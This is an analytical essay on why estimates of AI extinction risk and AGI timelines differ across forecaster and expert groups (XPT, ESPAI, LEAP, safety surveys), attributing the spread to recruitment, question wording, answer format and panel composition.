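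Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a different survey with results at the end of 2025. On a very hard mathematics test, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents guessed too low on cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), but too high on a software engineering test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They were forecasting only about a year ahead, whereas the XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and looked nearly three years ahead. These differences in horizon and date probably matter more here than who the respondents were.

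Superforecasters' short-range record may also soon stand out less. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on forecasting questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute says it expects many systems to rank above superforecasters on questions drawn from datasets. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary of an earlier LEAP survey on this subject left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But if the claim of parity is right, anyone who trusts superforecasters on extinction because of their short-range record has the same reason to trust the models' estimates.

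### Whether to trust one group more

The scores justify giving somewhat more weight to AI experts' forecasts of how fast AI will improve over the next few years. The experts' advantage may already have shrunk, since by 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than its experts did.

The accuracy scores are only weak evidence about extinction risk. Most of the XPT's gap remained when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and none of the settled questions was about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The debates don't favour either side. The concerned group changed its estimates by more percentage points, but mostly because of the news.

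Karger declines to pick a group, and told Rodriguez and Harris that there are reasonable arguments for each. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy in ordinary times, while people at the frontier of AI may be the only ones who understand a technology that is changing this fast. He also resists choosing a number in between, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

His reasons concern recruitment and how hard it is to estimate small probabilities. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours on a tournament, which would make the expert median too low. But three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than their peers. There is also very little evidence on whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-thousand one.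 When the organisers showed members of the public example odds for rare events, several just picked the lowest odds on the list.

Karger suggests testing any decision against both groups' estimates. If a safety programme would be worth its cost at any extinction risk above 0.1%, then 0.38% and 3% both justify it, and nobody needs to settle which group is right. If it would be worth its cost only above 1%, the decision depends on which group's estimate is used, and he thinks people should then be less confident in their conclusion. By his reasoning, though, the test should also include figures below 0.38% and above 3%.

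Many decisions might be the same whether the risk is low or high, judging by comments from participants in the 2023 project. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

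## How much of the spread comes from who was asked

In the XPT, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The superforecasters' median and the AI experts' median differed by a factor of eight. Group membership could therefore explain much of the difference between published medians but very little of the difference between individuals, so the two need separate calculations.

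### Differences between individuals

AI experts disagreed most about the near term. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* shows their estimates ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Their estimates for 2100 were closer together, spread fairly evenly from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty apart from two outliers. The 15 participants who specialised in existential risk in general agreed more closely, mostly to within one or two orders of magnitude. This may be because they know the subject well or because they belong to a small community, but 15 people are too few to tell which.

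Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted all 163 answers about AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and every kind of expert, into annual risks. Excluding the seven answers of zero, the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th. For extinction by nuclear war, the same ratio was 5,760. Grilo also compared ways of combining the answers into one figure. The ordinary mean was 0.12% a year and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 0.0055%. The choice of average therefore changed the result 22-fold, more than the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

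These percentiles allow a rough estimate of how much of the spread the labels "superforecaster" and "AI expert" explain. Converted back from annual risks to the whole period, the 5th percentile is about one in a million (9.4 × 10⁻⁷) and the 95th is 37%. Their log odds are −6.02 and −0.23, 5.80 apart. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is about 1.76 and the variance is 3.1.

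The medians of the two groups are 0.91 apart in log odds. There were 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so AI experts made up a quarter of the total. If everyone had given exactly their own group's median, the variance would have been:

0.25 × 0.75 × 0.91² ≈ 0.155

Group labels explain about 5% of the total variance of 3.1. Someone guessing a participant's log odds would typically miss by 1.76 units without knowing the participant's group, and by 1.72 units if they knew it. A randomly chosen AI expert will have given a higher figure than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 65% of the time.

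The calculation assumes that the answers follow a bell curve in log odds, that the gap between the medians equals the gap between the averages, and that the spread among all 163 answers is close to the spread in these two groups. The first assumption is clearly wrong. The median of the pooled answers is about 1%, or −2.0 in log odds, which is 4.0 units above the 5th percentile but only 1.8 below the 95th. The result depends on how one treats this long tail of tiny probabilities.

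| Method | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Log odds, spread from the 5th and 95th percentiles | 5% |
| Log odds, spread from the upper half of answers | 13% |
| Log odds, spread from the lower half of answers | 3% |
| Zeros counted as one in a quadrillion, gap between medians | 2% |
| Zeros counted as one in a quadrillion, gap between averages | 6% |
| Percentages, gap between medians | 1% |
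| Percentages, if the averages are 10 points apart | 15% |

The upper half of the answers is much less scattered than the lower half, so the labels look more informative when the spread is measured on the upper half alone. This measure is a better choice for anyone who thinks people can't tell one in a million from one in a billion, because it ignores most of that difference.

Including the zeros means replacing them with an arbitrary number. Using one in a quadrillion roughly triples the variance. The gap between the medians doesn't change, so its share of the variance drops to 2%. But six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters, so including them would also lower the superforecasters' average by almost a whole unit, which brings the share back up to about 6%.

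On the ordinary percentage scale, one in a million and one in a billion are both practically zero, so almost all the variance comes from people who gave high answers. The medians are only 2.6 percentage points apart and the standard deviation is roughly 11, so the labels explain about 1% of the variance. The averages are probably further apart than the medians because a few very high answers raise the averages. If the gap were 10 points, the labels would explain 15%.

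In all of these versions, the labels explain at most about a seventh of the variance. Some of the rest is probably error, which no label could explain. One participant recalled a teammate who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and another teammate who put the number of humans who will live in the future at less than 100. If half of the variance came from mistakes and careless answers, the labels would explain about 10% of the real disagreement instead of 5%.

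Machine learning researchers also disagree widely, even though ESPAI recruits them all in the same way. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania gives the quartiles of the survey's 2024 round as 1%, 10% and 25%. The middle half of the answers therefore spans 1.52 units of log odds, compared with 0.91 between the XPT's two medians. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to rely on. That is fair about the size of the risk, though three-quarters of respondents put it at 1% or more.

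### Differences between published medians

Taking a median removes most of the variation between individuals, so differences that barely help predict one person's answer can account for most of the gap between surveys. The table lists the medians from the main studies in order of size.

| Group and study | Recruited through | Question | Year | Median | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT | Forecasting records | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2022 | 0.38% | −2.42 |
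| National security professionals, Institute for Security and Technology | Professional networks | Extinction from AI within 50 years | 2026 | Below 1% | Below −2.00 |
| AI experts, XPT | Open call | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2022 | 3% | −1.51 |
| Machine learning researchers, ESPAI | Publication lists | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI | 2023 | 5% | −1.28 |
| Machine learning researchers, ESPAI | Publication lists | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2024 | 10% | −0.95 |
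| AI safety and governance researchers, Clarke and colleagues | Safety organisations | Existential catastrophe from AI, at any time | 2020 | 10% | −0.95 |
| AI safety leaders, summit survey | Invitations to the event | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 2026 | 25% | −0.48 |
| AI safety specialists, Bensinger | Safety organisations | Much less valuable future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 2021 | 30% | −0.37 |

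The superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% are 1.94 units apart. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts were 0.91 units apart, or 47% of that distance, even though they answered the same question in the same months. That part must come from who the participants were, whether because of their profession or how they were recruited.

The 47% depends on which of the XPT's figures one uses. The gap is 44% of the distance from the superforecasters to the summit in the follow-up survey, where the medians were 0.225% and 2%, and 61% before the debates, when the medians were 0.5% and 6%. The earlier figures may be the fairer comparison, because nobody in the other surveys had spent months arguing with opponents before answering. The medians also come from small groups, and chance could move the gap by a few tenths of a unit in either direction. The data therefore support no estimate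 more precise than "about half".

The other half, from the AI experts' 3% to the safety leaders' 25%, is 1.03 units. The summit's question also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI, and its attendees came from a different network and answered more than three years later. If attendees shared Shlegeris's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, the broader question would account for 0.70 units, leaving 0.33 for recruitment and date. If they thought three-quarters of the risk was extinction, it would account for only 0.16, leaving 0.87.

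The date of a survey may not contribute much to the spread. Between 2023 and 2024, the mean answer to ESPAI's general extinction question rose by only 0.06 units. Safety specialists could have changed their minds faster, but no one has surveyed the same kind of specialist twice with the same question.

Groups of similar specialists can also have very different medians when the question changes. Clarke's and Bensinger's surveys were both of people who work on AI safety, but their medians are 0.59 units apart, almost two-thirds of the gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters.

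ESPAI's median of 5% and the XPT's median of 3% are only 0.23 units apart, perhaps only because a more worried group answered the XPT's narrower question. ESPAI's question was broader and open-ended, which should have drawn higher answers. If machine learning researchers had answered the XPT's question, they would probably have given less than 5%, and perhaps less than 3%.

The gap between groups also varies by question, so the contributions of group and question can't simply be added. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT's domain experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9%. For extinction, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%. The gap is 0.40 units for catastrophe and 0.80 for extinction, so the same people at the same time disagreed twice as much about the more extreme outcome. The XPT's gap over AI extinction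 was also wider for a nearer deadline.

In the institute's 2023 debate study, the two sides' final medians for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 2.3 units apart. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* puts their medians for a broader set of harms over the next thousand years only 0.19 units apart. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed about this century, so the contrast is sharper than it would be in an ordinary sample. Still, organisers can make experts look much more divided, or much closer to agreement, by choosing the question.

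Assumptions about AI progress matter in the same way. The same panel of LEAP experts gave a median probability of an AI catastrophe of 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. These medians are 0.74 units apart, about four-fifths of the XPT gap.

### What the answer format did to the public's estimates

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%.

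The organisers then tried another format in a follow-up with people from the same sample. They showed ten examples of the odds of various events, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Participants then filled in the missing number in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. (Some accounts attach the 1-in-30-million figure to extinction from any cause, but the working paper gives it for AI.)

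The drop for extinction from any cause is 5.9 units of log odds, three times the distance between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25%. The switch to odds also reversed the order of the public and the superforecasters. The public's median for AI extinction was about five times the superforecasters' when the public answered in percentages, but about 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' tournament figure when the public answered in odds.

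The follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples at the same time. People mostly see percentages used for events that might well happen, such as rain or an election victory, and odds used for lotteries, so the format may have made tiny numbers feel appropriate. The examples may also have lowered answers, since several were extremely unlikely events. To separate the effects, the researchers could show one group the rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events only, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

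Nobody has published the same experiment with experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably move less than the public's, but even a much smaller shift would matter. If the AI experts moved a tenth as far in log odds as the public did and the superforecasters didn't move, the experts' median would fall from 3% to 0.8%, and nearly two-thirds of the gap would disappear. If both groups moved equally, the gap would stay the same size on that scale, and both headline figures would be wrong by the same factor. The experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt the absolute figures than to doubt that the groups disagree.

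Surveys of the public can differ a lot even without such a large change of format. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), its earlier survey found that the median American respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median among the XPT's graduates was 2%. These medians are 0.94 units apart, slightly more than the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters. Graduates might be less worried than other people, but neither group had special knowledge of AI or forecasting, so a gap of that size does not necessarily reflect expertise.

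### Dates for human-level AI

Groups differ less over dates when they answer the same question at the same time. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave median AGI dates of 2050 and 2047, three years apart. ESPAI's 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, although both came from the same survey of the same profession. Different respondents answered about HLMI (1,714 people) and FAOL (774), but the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

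Grace and colleagues say the difference would seem to be a framing effect insofar as both questions describe the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also cites the gap as a framing effect, but it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is Müller and Bostrom's definition from 2012–13, which is much easier to meet than ESPAI's. Both of ESPAI's definitions are demanding, but a reader of the review would reasonably think that much of the gap came from comparing an easy milestone with a hard one.

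Changing only the answer format shifted HLMI estimates by 17 years. Estimates from the summit's AI safety leaders and LEAP's experts also differed by 17 years, but the two groups used different definitions of AGI, so this gap isn't evidence that profession matters more than format.

Estimates also depend on the year of the survey. Portfolio reports that ESPAI respondents in 2016 put a 50% chance of HLMI 45 years away, while respondents at the end of 2024 put it 18 years away. The forecast date moved 19 years earlier in eight years, a shift more than six times as large as the gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters.

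Measuring gaps in years, however, makes some differences look bigger than they are. Someone who expects AGI in 5 years and someone who expects it in 20 disagree more in practice than two people who say 80 and 95. Ratios of waiting times account for this. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the expected wait was 93 years for FAOL and 24 for HLMI, a ratio of 3.9. In 2026, LEAP's experts expected to wait 24 years for AGI and the safety leaders 7, a ratio of 3.4, which is nearly as large, though the definitions still differ. The ratio between LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question, is only 1.14.

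| Comparison | What differs | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters and experts, 2026 | Respondents | 3 | 1.14 |
| Two answer formats for HLMI, ESPAI 2023 | Format | 17 | 2.0 |
| Safety leaders and LEAP experts, 2026 | Respondents and definition | 17 | 3.4 |
| HLMI and FAOL, ESPAI 2023 | Question | 69 | 3.9 |

The cleanest comparison between groups gives the smallest difference on either scale. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagreed more on other questions about AI progress, such as driverless cars, so their agreement about AGI may be partly chance.

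### Panels made up of several groups

A median also depends on how many people from each group are on the panel. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of superforecasters like the XPT's and safety leaders like the summit's, and nobody's answer about AI risk changes. If the log odds in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the panel's median is halfway between the two groups' medians, at base-10 log odds of −1.45, or 3.4%. That is close to the 3% from the XPT's AI experts, although the panel contains nobody from that group.

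The next table varies the mix of groups. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.1 units in each, about what the quartiles of ESPAI's 2024 round imply for machine learning researchers.

| Safety leaders' share of the panel | Panel median |
|---|---|
| None | 0.38% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% |
| All | 25% |

Increasing the share of safety leaders on the panel from a quarter to three-quarters raises the median about 13-fold, which is more than the difference between the XPT's two groups. The organiser could describe any of these panels as "forecasters and AI risk specialists".

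The figures would change if one group's answers were closer together than the other's. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 units, a third of the 1.76 estimated for the XPT. With those two spreads, the median of an even mix is about 10% instead of 3.4%. The leaders' answers are so close together that the panel's median can't fall much without leaving most of them above it, while the superforecasters' answers are so spread out that raising the median by a unit puts only a few more of them below it.

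The XPT itself was a mixed panel. Grilo's annual figure for the median of all the non-zero answers is equivalent to about a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A single figure for the tournament would therefore have been nearly three times the superforecasters' median and a third of the AI experts' median. It would have been higher if more superforecasters had dropped out, or if the organisers had recruited more AI experts and fewer specialists in other risks, even with everyone's opinions unchanged.

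A panel's composition matters less when its groups give similar estimates. Giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism barely changed LEAP's early results, which mostly concerned capabilities, adoption and the economy. The same adjustment could change estimates of extinction risk much more, because the groups differ most on that question.
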